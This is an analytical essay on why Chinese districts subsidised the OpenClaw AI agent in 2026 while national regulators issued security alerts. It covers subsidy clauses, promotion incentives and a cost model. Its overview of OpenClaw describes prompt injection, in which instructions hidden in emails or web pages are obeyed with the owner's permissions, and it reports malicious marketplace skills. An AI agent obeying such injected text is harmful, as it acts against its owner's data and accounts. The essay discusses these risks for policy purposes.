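# Local Subsidies and Central Security Regulators in the Spread of AI Agents in China

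## OpenClaw, the AI Plus policy and the bodies involved

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on a computer on its own. In March 2026 parts of the Chinese state offered firms money to use it while other parts warned about its security. Longgang, a district of the southern city of Shenzhen, released a draft subsidy package on 7 March, and a high-tech zone in the eastern city of Wuxi followed on 9 March, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese local governments roll out subsidies to attract OpenClaw AI developers*. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, issued an alert about OpenClaw on 10 March. Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) reported both the alert and the local incentives. The industry ministry's vulnerability platform published precautions on 11 March.

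### How OpenClaw works

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent software, applies the term "autonomous AI agent" only to programs in which a language model acts as the controller. The program must also retain information between interactions, plan several steps towards a goal, call outside tools to carry out the plan, and be able to do so without asking for approval at each step.

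Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. After Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised trademark concerns, the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later. Within four days of the second change, it had gained 60,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Chinese users call it the "lobster", after its logo. By 10 March every major Chinese cloud platform offered one-click installation, according to a CNCERT alert covered in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026). *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, an article from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the security firm SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active copies in China and 48,900 in the United States in mid-March.

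OpenClaw has no language model of its own, so the user connects one from an American company such as OpenAI or a Chinese one such as MiniMax. A process called the gateway runs continuously on the user's machine or a rented cloud server and links the model to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram or, in China, WeChat and Feishu (an office messaging app). When the user sends a request by chat, the model reads it, together with notes the program has kept from earlier tasks, and chooses an action, such as opening a file, fetching a web page or running a command in the shell, a text interface that can control the whole computer. OpenClaw performs the action and passes the result back to the model, which chooses the next one. This repeats until the model has finished the task or the user steps in. Li and colleagues found no default limit on the number of rounds.

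Users can add abilities by installing "skills", packages that combine instructions for the model with tools and code. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, the project's marketplace. Security researchers identified 1,184 malicious skills there.

All this requires broad permissions. An assistant that sorts email needs the login to the mailbox, and one that repairs a program needs permission to change files and run commands. OpenClaw therefore works with the full privileges of the account it runs under, typically its owner's main account. Its documentation warns that it can run any shell command, read and write files, and message anyone if the owner connects WhatsApp. OpenClaw can ask for confirmation before it runs a command, but for a single trusted user it does not ask by default, which the developers say is intentional. Running commands in a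 sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do, is also optional.

The model receives its owner's instructions and text from strangers in the same form, so an attacker can hide an instruction in an email or web page. A model that follows the instruction acts with the owner's permissions. This attack is called prompt injection, and OpenClaw's developers state that nobody has solved it. Li and colleagues attribute the risk to the agent's combined ability to see private data, take in outside content, and act on outside services. Removing any of these abilities would make the assistant safer but much less useful.

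The subsidies went largely to firms, but the developers designed OpenClaw's security for one trusted user per gateway. They accept that a company team may share an agent if its members trust one another and the agent runs on a dedicated machine with its own accounts. A company that installs OpenClaw on an ordinary office computer does not meet those conditions.

### Who wrote the subsidy packages

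Below the central government, China has provinces, then cities, then districts and counties. Governments also set aside development zones for industry, which have their own administrations and incentives. The early March packages came from near the bottom of this hierarchy. Longgang is a district of Shenzhen, and Wuxi's package came from its national high-tech zone. In Qianhai, a development zone in Shenzhen, the Qianhai Authority also includes OpenClaw deployment in its *前海OPC社区配套支持措施*, a list of support measures for one-person companies, in which a single founder uses AI tools in place of staff.

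The Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (measures to support OpenClaw and one-person companies) cites two higher-level policies in its opening sentence. The first is a Shenzhen city plan for 2026 and 2027 to make the city a leader in one-person AI companies, and the second is AI Plus, the central policy for spreading AI through the economy. The central government had asked for agents in general, the city wanted one-person companies, and the district chose a particular program. The State Council wrote AI Plus three months before Steinberger released OpenClaw, so the policy could not have named it.

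Central agencies reach places like Longgang through local offices. Under an arrangement known as dual leadership, a local office answers both to the office above it in its own agency and to the leaders of the place where it sits, but the two do not have equal power over it. *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu, 2024) draws on three months of fieldwork in 2022 in a county-level cyberspace office in eastern China, including interviews with 42 current and former staff. The office had seven formal employees. The cyberspace office above it offered occasional professional guidance, while the local Party committee controlled its staffing, budget, promotions and punishments.

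The study covers one office, whose daily work was monitoring online criticism, so it is not evidence of how any cyberspace office treated OpenClaw. But Zhang and colleagues note that dual leadership is common across Chinese government, including in the police. An official in such an office who objected to the district's lobster subsidies would be opposing the people who decide on their promotion. The March alerts came from national bodies, whose staff do not depend on Longgang or Wuxi for their careers.

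### The central bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the strongest legal powers over software of this kind. According to *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, CAC grew out of an office that the government set up in 2011 to manage online content, and laws passed in 2016 and 2021 extended its reach to cybersecurity, data security and personal information. CAC writes rules, grants licences and imposes fines, including one of US$1.2 billion on the ride-hailing company DiDi in 2022. It also registers generative AI services before companies may offer them to the public. It is formally both a Party and a state body, and DigiChina found it less transparent than an ordinary ministry.

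CNCERT sits under CAC, according to Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). It issues technical warnings and guidance, while CAC has the power to punish.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes the technology industry and oversees its network security. Its NVDB platform, which collects and publishes threats and software flaws, is part of its security work. The NVDB wrote its advice on OpenClaw with agent providers, operators of vulnerability databases and security firms, according to the text in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!*. A single bureau can also do both jobs. In July 2021 the ministry's cybersecurity bureau drafted a growth plan for the security industry and gave the public four days to comment on it, according to MIIT's *Open Solicitation of Opinions on the Three-Year Action Plan* (2021).

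The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, in charge of coordinating AI Plus. The NDRC's role is to promote AI adoption, and CAC has since moved closer to that position. In May 2026 CAC joined the NDRC and MIIT in issuing the Implementation Opinions on agents, encouraging deployment across nineteen kinds of use while also asking for safety. Ifri (2022), a French think tank, called the cluster of bodies that govern China's internet a "noodle bowl". Of the bodies here, CNCERT comes closest to a pure security role and has the least enforcement power.

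### Which documents bind

A document's title is a poor guide to its legal force. Longgang's draft subsidy package and the generative AI regulation that CAC issued in 2023 both have "measures" in their English titles, though the Chinese terms differ. Companies can face penalties for breaking the CAC regulation, while the Longgang draft only offers money. The table ranks the main types of document by legal force, from strongest to weakest.

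| Document | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law (2016) |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, below laws | Network Data Security Management Regulations (2024) |
| Departmental measure | Ministries, CAC | Binding, below regulations | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) |
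| Opinions and notices | State Council, ministries, CAC | Guidance to officials and industry; no penalty of their own | AI Plus (2025); Implementation Opinions on agents (2026) |
| Draft for comment | Any level of government | None until the issuer adopts it | Longgang's package of 7 March 2026 |
| Security alert | CNCERT, NVDB | Advice; no penalty of its own | OpenClaw alerts of March 2026 |

According to DigiChina, departmental rules are binding under China's Legislation Law, while opinions and notices from administrative agencies are not legally enforceable. This supports the distinction between the third and fourth rows. CAC's provisions are somewhat harder to classify. The 2021 law on personal information refers to "CAC provisions" where such laws normally refer to departmental rules, and DigiChina could not determine whether CAC's provisions are departmental rules or a separate class.

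Opinions can still influence many officials, even though ignoring them breaks no law. The State Council addressed the AI Plus opinions to every provincial government and ministry, and the central leadership appoints the people who run them. Officials who ignore such a document risk their careers, while a private company that ignores it risks much less.

The bottom two rows are weak for different reasons. A draft has no effect until it is adopted. Longgang took comments until 6 April, and its text still had blanks for the starting date. Because a district cannot pass legislation in China, even the final version could only commit the district's own money and set conditions for receiving it. An alert takes effect on publication but is only advice. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) described the NVDB's list for OpenClaw as "six dos and six don'ts". The Chinese text uses the verb "prohibit"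 several times, but its heading presents the whole list as suggestions. The NVDB took a similar approach to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in July 2026. According to China Economic Review's *China issues security alert over Claude Code* (2026), it alleged a serious "backdoor" that could send sensitive information, including users' locations, to remote servers without their consent, and advised users to uninstall or upgrade the program.

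Ignoring an alert is therefore not an offence in itself, but the law still applies. A firm that leaks its customers' records through a badly configured agent can breach the Personal Information Protection Law whether or not it read CNCERT's warning.

Rules in China tend to gain legal rank as a technology matures. Lu Xu, a specialist in Chinese law at Lancaster University, told Domino Theory that a ministry-level measure comes first, then perhaps a State Council regulation, then a national law. In the same article, Alfred Wu of the National University of Singapore expected a ministry-level regulation on agents at some point. The opinions that the three agencies issued in May 2026 rank one step below such a regulation.

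### The central signals for adoption

Local officials who wanted to back OpenClaw in March 2026 could cite two central texts. The older is AI Plus, which the State Council (2025) formulated on 21 August 2025 and released on 26 August. Its numerical targets are for the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

The 70% target combines agents with devices, which include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables. The State Council did not define whether the percentage refers to people, households or firms. China might reach 70% mainly through sales of new phones, with agents still uncommon. The target is therefore a weaker commitment to agents than it seems from the number alone, and it sets no quota for any province or city.

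The rest of the document is more favorable to programs like OpenClaw. The State Council asked for support for open-source projects and companies that sell "Agent as a Service", and for more tolerance of failed trials. It also wanted public funding and procurement to help, and told every region to adapt the policy to local conditions. In Clause 14, on security, it called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems. CNCERT could therefore claim to be carrying out AI Plus when it issued its alert, with as much justification as Longgang had when it offered subsidies.

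The second text, which covers the subject more briefly, is the Chinese government's *Report on the Work of the Government*, which the premier delivered to the national legislature on 5 March 2026, two days before Longgang released its draft. In it the government promised to "promote faster application of new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents" and to support open-source AI communities. China Daily (2026) noted that no earlier work report had mentioned AI agents. The draft five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature received the same day, also lists AI agents among the technologies to encourage, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

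CnTechPost called the local packages a direct response to the work report, which is probably too strong for Longgang. Two days is very little time to draft ten measures, and the preamble cites the city plan and AI Plus but not the report. More likely, the district already had the package ready and chose to publish it that week because of the report.

In the same report, under the heading of a unified national market, the government promised to regulate how localities promote their economies, to issue lists of dos and don'ts for attracting investment, and to "better regulate policies on tax breaks and government subsidies". These promises are a caution for districts considering subsidies. The government also acknowledged that some local governments face severe budget imbalances. Shenzhen, however, is one of the country's richest cities.

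## Why local governments pay for new technology

Longgang published its draft two days after the premier had promised tighter rules on local subsidies. Its officials had reasons to go ahead anyway, most of which predate AI. When the central government names a priority, provinces and cities restate it in their own plans. District officials know their superiors watch the local economy and notice who acts on the plans. Once one district has acted, its neighbours look slow, and they can easily copy its measures.

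Economists have tested most of this account against data, and the evidence is weakest for its best-known claim, that officials win promotion by producing economic growth.

### Growth and promotion

In China, higher-level Party committees choose local leaders, and can compare officials of the same rank and promote those whose local economies grow fastest. Economists call this a promotion tournament. If it works as they describe, ambitious officials have a personal reason to spend public money on attracting companies.

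*Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) is one of the most cited tests of whether economic results affect officials' careers. It covers the top leaders of China's provinces from 1979 to 1995 and finds that those with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average performance over a leader's tenure mattered more than performance in any single year.

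Later researchers could not reproduce the finding that economic growth helps officials win promotion. *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao 2024) reports that a 2010 study by a team including Tao found no effect after correcting errors in the data. Su and Tao's own study covers every provincial party secretary and governor from 1978 to 2020. Growth again made no measurable difference, but having once worked with the country's top leader raised an official's chance of promotion in a given year by 7.5 percentage points, when the average chance was about 10%. When Su and Tao compared the same officials before and after a change of national leader gave them this connection or removed it, the advantage was 17.5 points.

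Wiebe (2021), in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, also found no correlation between growth and promotion one tier lower, among the leaders of prefecture-level cities. Wiebe reran the analyses in the main papers that had found one, and showed that their results came from data errors or disappeared under reasonable changes to the statistical methods.

The evidence that officials win promotion by delivering economic growth looks stronger for counties, which sit on the same administrative tier as districts like Longgang. In Su and Tao's survey of the literature, all three studies that cover county leaders find that growth helps their chances of promotion. Wiebe also found some support at this level, but describes it as only a correlation. None of the three studies has data later than 2016, so they cannot show how superiors treat district officials now.

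The Party's formal assessment system gives growth too little weight to support the tournament idea, in which local officials compete for promotion by producing economic growth. According to Su and Tao, work achievement is one of five assessment headings, the opinions of colleagues and superiors decide the final rating, and no rule ties the rating to promotion. In one annual assessment in Gansu, a poor northwestern province, the assessors found only 1% of 2,038 leading officials unfit for their posts or for higher ones.

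Officials may want growth even if it does nothing for their careers. Wiebe mentions, without endorsing it, an argument that a 1994 tax reform explains much of their behaviour. The reform shifted revenue to the central government, and local governments pursued growth to make up the loss. On this view, a district wants software companies for the taxes they pay.

### Being seen to respond

Officials' promotions may depend more on the results they report than on those they achieve. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang studied how mayors enforced the one-child policy. They found that the performance mayors reported predicted promotion, while a measure mayors could not manipulate did not. The researchers think the government wanted to reward merit but underestimated how hard it was to verify.

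A subsidy package suits that kind of system well. A district can publish one within days and count the grants and newly registered companies within months, long before anyone can tell whether agents have made those companies more productive.

KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* (2026), a republished Nikkei Asia article, quotes an official in an eastern province on the pressure to keep up with AI. Her city had set up an AI task force with nine working groups and was about to release its own OpenClaw policies. She thought many of these moves simply followed the trend, and said her whole province had little foundation in the industry. But she said officials had to keep talking about AI, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind".

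That account comes from one anonymous official. The broadest evidence on how local governments follow central priorities comes from *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (2025), in which Fang, Li and Lu used large language models to read 3 million documents that central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022. They identified about 770,000 of these as industrial policies and recorded which industries and policy tools each one favoured.

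Cities tended to back the same industries as their province, usually in the same year. They followed the central government less closely, which makes sense if officials answer mainly to the level directly above them. Until 2013, cities' choices had little measurable connection with the central government's. The connection then became clearly positive as Beijing took back control over local policy.

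Cities also followed more closely in provinces with many cities, where more leaders compete for the same few promotions. They followed less closely when their leaders shared a hometown, college or former workplace with higher-level officials. Fang and colleagues stress that these patterns are descriptive and do not prove that ambition causes the conformity. But if officials were only responding to local economic conditions, the number of rival cities probably would not matter so much.

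Richer cities followed their superiors less and used new policy tools earlier, so Longgang, in wealthy Shenzhen, is probably more a pioneer than a follower. The official quoted by KrASIA sounds more like a follower.

### How the packages spread

Within about a week of Longgang's draft, the high-tech zone in Hefei, an inland provincial capital, announced 15 measures for OpenClaw and similar projects, and the smaller city of Changshu announced 13. KrASIA compares this to early 2025, when local governments rushed to adopt models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for drafting documents and answering the public. But the same official said that her government now mostly used Doubao, a ByteDance product, and that talk of DeepSeek had "quietly died down".

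Fang and colleagues find that policies in cities of the same province have grown more alike over the years, and suggest several reasons. Cities follow the same instructions from higher levels of government, compete for the same supply chains, and imitate whatever seems to have worked elsewhere. Leaders who move from one city to another also tend to favour the same industries in both.

Rivalry between provinces also encourages this spending. Lu Xu, a specialist in Chinese law at Lancaster University, told Domino Theory that Jiangsu feels pressure from neighbouring Zhejiang, whose capital, Hangzhou, has become a leader in humanoid robots. Wuxi and Changshu are both in Jiangsu.

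Copying other local governments has drawbacks, and Xi Jinping asked in 2025 whether every province needed to pursue AI. Fang and colleagues ranked cities by how early they began to support each industry. Support was associated with more new companies and more investment, but the investment gain was smaller in cities that joined later. Companies in those cities also saw smaller gains in revenue and profit, or even losses. Late-joining cities were less likely to pick industries in which they already had an advantage, and they relied more on simple tools such as cash subsidies and cheap land, while pioneers made more use of research support and industrial clusters.

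Some of this may reflect weaker cities joining later, rather than harm from joining late. Overcapacity is another possible cause, and the timing of central and local restrictions fits it. The industries that city governments turned against were usually ones whose companies had already received unusually large subsidies. Even then, the rate at which new companies entered took about two years to fall. A district that subsidises agents in 2026 could therefore still attract founders well after higher levels of government had changed their minds.

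### What a successful trial proves

Defenders of local subsidies can argue that somebody has to try new things first. China often tests a policy in a few places before adopting it nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 such experiments, which 98 central ministries and commissions had started since 1980.

In 80.7% of the experiments, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out, although the NDRC's own guidance asks for fairly representative sites. This was partly due to ambition, as cities took part in more experiments when their leaders had better prospects of promotion. Connections also mattered, as ministries assigned 28.8% more experiments to a province when someone who had worked there became minister.

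Local politicians who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3% more likely to be promoted. Taking part in a failed one brought no such gain, but officials who volunteer can expect a failure to attract little attention, because the central government rarely cancels failed experiments openly and usually just lets them stop spreading.

Local governments also supported their experiments with extra money, spending almost 5% more in the policy area under test during a trial. This extra spending did not appear when the policy went national. The central government did not fully account for any of this when it judged the results. It was more likely to adopt a policy nationally if the test sites were rich or received a windfall from land sales during the trial. Wang and Yang (2025) kept these main findings in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

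No ministry had assigned Longgang's package as a pilot, so the numbers do not apply to it directly, but the same problem of interpretation does. If OpenClaw does well in Longgang with the support of Shenzhen's engineers and budget, that is weak evidence of how it would do in a rural county in Gansu.

### Jobs, computing power and tight budgets

Some motives were particular to 2026. Hefei's package promotes one-person companies, and KrASIA ties their appeal to worries about unemployment during an economic slowdown. Young people are the obvious target. When a graduate without a job offer registers a company, the district can report one more firm and one fewer jobseeker. A count of registrations would not show whether these companies earn their owners a living.

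The AI agents that districts promote for self-employment may also reduce hiring. KrASIA interviewed a content director at a large Chinese technology company who left OpenClaw working during the commute home and then found it had written a ten-page manual on making money from WeChat articles. Impressed, the director expected many people to lose their jobs to AI.

A second motive is to create demand for local computing power. Xu told Domino Theory that local governments now act as middlemen in AI, for instance by organising bidding between suppliers and users of computing power. OpenClaw calls on a language model at every step of a task, so each active user creates steady demand. Where a local computing centre has spare capacity, a voucher for free computing costs the government little more than the electricity, and the centre can report more customers. This reasoning fails if the centre is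 already busy, because the voucher then displaces a paying customer.

Vouchers also suit governments that are short of cash. Many local governments have invested in companies through guidance funds, which work like public venture capital funds. These funds have deployed at least US$500 billion, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In 2024 the number of new guidance funds fell by 32% and the capital pledged to them by 37%. Grants to listed companies and to small and medium-sized companies also fell. Tight budgets were one reason for these declines, and another was that the central government wanted the money to follow national priorities more closely.

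A government in this position has good reason to prefer rent relief and vouchers to cash. Letting a founder use an empty office the district already owns costs almost nothing if no other tenant wants it. A voucher costs nothing until a company uses it, and the company can spend it only on its intended purpose. Fang and colleagues found that, under older policies, poorer cities relied more on cheap land, while richer ones could afford deeper tax cuts. Only 41% of the industrial policies they studied mentioned fiscal subsidies. Longgang can afford to be more generous, and its draft offers cash as well as services.

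### A district's calculation and the country's

A small model helps to explain how a district can act sensibly in its own interest and still leave the country worse off. Suppose that a firm will deploy an agent only if the district supports it. The district gains B from the deployment, in taxes, jobs and new business, and pays a subsidy s. The expected security loss, L, is the cost of a breach multiplied by its probability. The district government bears a share k of that loss. It promotes the deployment when

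B − s − kL > 0.

The country bears the whole of L. The subsidy itself drops out, because it only moves money from one party in China to another. The country therefore gains when

B − L > 0.

In a hypothetical case, the deployment brings the district 100,000 yuan and the subsidy is 40,000. There is a 2% chance of a breach that would cost 10 million yuan, so the expected loss, L, is 200,000. The district bears a tenth of any loss, so k is 0.1. The district's expected gain is 40,000 yuan, so it promotes the deployment, even though the country's expected net loss is 100,000.

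A low k is realistic for this kind of software because the customers whose records leak may live anywhere in China, and the firm itself pays for much of the damage. The local cyberspace office also depends on local leaders, so it is unlikely to press them about the harm. A security alert does not change k, although it may lower L if firms follow the advice.

The central government has four ways to change the result. It can raise k by holding local officials accountable for losses, lower L through security standards, attach conditions to the subsidy, or block the deployment. The table shows the effect of each on the same invented case, in yuan. It assumes that proper safeguards would cut L to 50,000 but make the technology less convenient for the firm, lowering B to 80,000.

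| What the centre does | District's result | Country's result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 − 40,000 − 20,000 = 40,000; it subsidises | 100,000 − 200,000 = −100,000 |
| Raises k to 0.35 | 100,000 − 40,000 − 70,000 = −10,000; it does not subsidise | 0 |
| Requires safeguards, by a general standard or as a condition of the subsidy | 80,000 − 40,000 − 5,000 = 35,000; it subsidises | 80,000 − 50,000 = 30,000 |
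| Blocks the deployment | 0 | 0 |

Raising k, the district's share of the loss, discourages harmful deployments without anyone in Beijing having to judge each one. With these figures, any k above 0.3 is enough to stop this deployment. If k is too high, though, the district will refuse some deployments that are good for the country, because it pays the subsidy as well as its share of the loss. If L were 70,000 yuan, for example, the country would gain 30,000 yuan, but a district with a k of 1 would lose 10,000. At a k of 0.6, the district would accept exactly those deployments that benefit the country. No real government could set k so precisely, but the example shows that full liability is not ideal.

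Safeguards give the best result in the table because the country keeps most of the benefit. A standard covers every firm, including those that never ask for a subsidy, but enforcing it requires inspections. A subsidy condition applies only to firms that take the money, but the district can enforce it by withholding payment.

But the district has little reason to impose such conditions on its own. In the example, they leave the country 130,000 yuan better off but the district 5,000 worse off, because it gives up 20,000 in business and its share of the loss falls by only 15,000. Founders would also find a neighbouring district without conditions more attractive. The central government would probably have to make the conditions compulsory everywhere.

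Blocking makes sense when nobody can estimate or reduce L. But a general ban also stops low-risk uses. A firm that runs an agent on an isolated machine with no customer data might face an expected loss of only 10,000 yuan, and banning that use would cost the country 90,000 yuan.

Central control also has wider costs. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) studied millions of policy documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that tighter central control after 2013 reduced the adaptation of policies to local conditions. In a 2025 working paper, they estimated that the economic costs of centralising policymaking were well above the benefits. Security rules may be an exception, since a malicious skill is as dangerous in Wuxi as in Shenzhen.

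B can also overstate the national gain, because some of it may come from other districts. If 70,000 of the 100,000 yuan is business that a firm would otherwise have done elsewhere in China, the district's calculation is unchanged, but the country gains only 30,000 yuan before any security loss. Even safeguards that cut L to 50,000 yuan would not make the subsidy worthwhile for the country. Security policy can do little about this problem. The premier's promise to regulate how localities compete for investment addresses it more directly.

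The model treats L as known, but in March 2026 it was not, because agents were too new for anyone to have a good record of how often they caused serious breaches. If the chance of a breach in the example were 0.5% instead of 2%, L would be 50,000 and the country would gain from the deployment even without safeguards. A district official and a CNCERT engineer could disagree about OpenClaw simply because they guessed that percentage differently. Many losses may also happen at the same time, since one malicious skill can reach thousands of users, and a country might reasonably fear one large failure more than many small ones with the same expected loss.

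The officials who make these decisions have different interests from their district. In Su and Tao's data, provincial leaders had been in office for only about three years on average. An official who expects to move on soon can take credit for a popular package and leave a later breach to a successor. Such an official bears a share of the loss smaller than k, and possibly close to zero, unless the centre holds officials responsible after they move. The official also does not personally pay s, so publishing a package that impresses superiors may be worthwhile for them even when the district's net benefit is negative.

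One omission in the model works in the opposite direction, because it leaves out the benefit to other places, which can learn from a district's mistakes with a new technology without bearing the losses themselves. If this benefit were counted, some deployments that look like a loss would be worthwhile, provided the district reported honestly what went wrong.

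## What the 2026 local subsidy packages paid for

Longgang's draft of 7 March 2026 offered most of its money as partial reimbursement to firms that bought an agent, paid for data or rented access to a model. Founders who moved to the district could also get housing and free computing, and a few young companies could sell a stake to the district's investment funds.

### Longgang's ten clauses

Under clause 1 of its package, the Longgang District government would pay commercial platforms a subsidy of unspecified size to open "lobster service zones" and install OpenClaw for users free of charge. Developers could receive up to 2 million yuan (about US$290,000) for contributing important code to international open-source communities, publishing skills for Longgang's main industries, or connecting agents to robots.

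Under Clause 2, the district would waive fees for de-identified public data on subjects such as transport and healthcare, and pay half the cost of services such as data labelling. It would also pay 30% of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device that comes with an agent ready to run.

Clause 3 contains the main subsidy for ordinary users, the "digital employee voucher". It covers up to 40% of what a firm spends on buying or building an OpenClaw system, with a limit of 2 million yuan per firm per year. A firm with a 1.5 million yuan project could receive up to 600,000 yuan. At the full 40% rate, the subsidy reaches its limit when a firm spends 5 million yuan, so a firm that spends 10 million can recover at most 20%.

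The voucher changes a firm's decision only on projects it would have turned down at full price. Suppose a firm expects a 1.5 million yuan project to bring in 1 million. It would lose 500,000 yuan without the voucher and gain 100,000 with it. A 40% subsidy makes projects profitable if they are worth between 60% and 100% of their cost. A firm whose project is worth more than its cost would have gone ahead anyway, but it still collects the money. Longgang could still defend the expense if other firms learn from these trials.

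The next three clauses subsidize particular kinds of use. Each year the district would choose outstanding OpenClaw projects in fields such as manufacturing and healthcare and refund 30% of their cost, up to 1 million yuan (clause 4). Companies that produce AI-generated content could recover 30% of the fees they pay to leading Chinese models, up to 1 million yuan a year (clause 5). Clause 6 offers three months of free computing to new arrivals in approved one-person-company communities, and up to 4 million yuan, or half the cost, for demonstration projects that could serve as a model for their industry.

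Under Clause 7, graduates who move their household registration to Longgang could receive up to 100,000 yuan, and founders could have two months of free lodging and up to 18 months of cheaper office space. The organisation that runs a one-person-company community could receive up to 4 million yuan a year, twice the voucher limit for a firm that uses an agent. Clauses 9 and 10 cover help with exporting, including part of the premium for export credit insurance, and competition prizes of up to 500,000 yuan.

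The largest figure, 10 million yuan in clause 8, is an equity investment, not a grant. Both the Chinese text and the district's own English account, Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026), describe it that way. The digest that accompanies Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) lists it as "seed funding" beside the project subsidies, so it is easy to mistake for one of them. The investing fund would receive shares in the company, so the founder would own less of it but would normally owe nothing if it failed.

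### The rule against stacking, and the missing security condition

The final sentence of clause 10 bars "the same entity" from collecting duplicate support and entitles it to the higher amount. The sentence's position makes it unclear whether this rule applies only to the competition prizes. If it does, one project could in principle qualify for the voucher at 40%, the award in clause 4 at 30% and the demonstration money in clause 6 at 50%. A firm that spent 1.5 million yuan could then collect 1.8 million, which Longgang is very unlikely to have intended.

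If the sentence applies to the whole package, then read literally it would make a founder who had accepted two months of free lodging give up the voucher, which is also odd. Longgang already had a better rule in its February 2026 draft revision of the district's general AI measures. The draft let an applicant choose the most generous policy for any one "matter" but not claim for the same matter twice. Under that rule a founder could keep both the lodging and the voucher, and nobody could recover the cost of a project more than once.

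None of the ten clauses requires a firm to secure the agent it installs. Clause 2 protects residents by having identifying details removed from the public datasets, but it does not limit what OpenClaw can do on a company's computer. Under Longgang's February revision, companies that make robots or smart hardware get an extra 10% if their products pass safety tests. The district could have offered a similar bonus for agents, though in March it would have struggled to find an accepted test for them. Two places in Jiangsu tried to solve that problem.

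### Wuxi, Changshu and the other packages

*China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, reports that six districts produced draft packages within a single week, with nearly identical policy tools. Almost all the packages combined free installation, cheaper computing and support for one-person companies. They differed more on security, as a Xinhua compilation of the drafts, republished by Huanqiu, shows.

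Wuxi's high-tech zone had the strictest terms. Anyone deploying OpenClaw would have to pass a "domestic-compatibility certification", which checks that software works with Chinese hardware and systems. Its stated purpose was to reduce supply-chain risk. Certification makes a firm less dependent on foreign suppliers, but it would not stop an agent from obeying an instruction hidden in an email. Wuxi's requirements for cloud platforms that offer OpenClaw address that danger more directly. The platforms would have to enforce least privilege, meaning that the agent gets only the permissions its task requires, block access to sensitive data directories, and run regular attack drills. A firm that installed OpenClaw on its own office computer could avoid these requirements.

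Changshu, a smaller city that Suzhou administers, instead offered to pay companies that check and certify skills for developers. This addresses the problem of malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace. Changshu planned to base the payment on both the number and quality of certifications. Quality is much harder to measure, and a certifier who earns more by approving more skills has a reason to work quickly.

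The table compares the packages. It includes Longhua, another Shenzhen district, because Longhua published a draft on 10 March, though Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026) describes a policy for AI agents in general, with no preference for OpenClaw. Jiemian News' *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom* also gives Hefei's terms, and GMT8 Press' *Nanjing Qixia District and Jiangning District issue "Raise Crayfish" policy* (2026) gives those of Qixia, a district of Nanjing. Xiaoshan is a district of Hangzhou.

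| Issuer | Main instruments | Highest published amounts | Security condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | Voucher for 40% of an agent project; free computing and lodging; equity | 2 million yuan a year per firm for vouchers; 10 million in equity | None |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | Full subsidy for platforms that install OpenClaw free; 20% of purchases for chosen demonstration projects | 1 million for platforms; 2 million for demonstrations; 5 million for robot and inspection technology | Domestic-compatibility certification; least privilege on cloud platforms |
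| Changshu | 30% of projects that serve manufacturers; free public data; 30 days of free office, lodging and meals | 1 million a year per firm; 3 million for service platforms; 6 million for projects in talent schemes | None on users; the city pays for certification of skills |
| Hefei high-tech zone | Computing vouchers, data subsidies, equity | 10 million per project | None in published summaries |
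| Longhua, Shenzhen | Computing vouchers; subsidies for 100 uses that firms compete to supply | 3 million for vouchers; 4 million per selected project; 20 million for shared platforms | None in published summaries |
| Qixia, Nanjing | Free installation and computing; subsidies for fees of Chinese models | None published | None in published summaries |
| Xiaoshan, Hangzhou | Similar tools, according to Cheng | None published | None in published summaries |

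The highest amounts are a poor guide to which place is most generous to a firm that wants to use an agent. Longhua's 20 million yuan is for building a platform that serves the whole industry, and the 10 million yuan offered by Hefei and by Longgang includes equity. For a 1.5 million yuan project in a factory, Longgang would pay up to 600,000 yuan and Changshu up to 450,000. Wuxi would pay 300,000 if the whole sum went on purchases and officials selected the project as a demonstration. Longgang's package, which had no security condition, was therefore the most attractive of the three, although a difference of 150,000 yuan would seldom persuade a factory to move.

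### What firms had reason to do and to neglect

Cheng argues that the districts had begun to compete on how many agents were running and how much computing they consumed. Local governments used to count the firms and workers they attracted. If Cheng is right, officials have an even stronger reason to reward use for its own sake.

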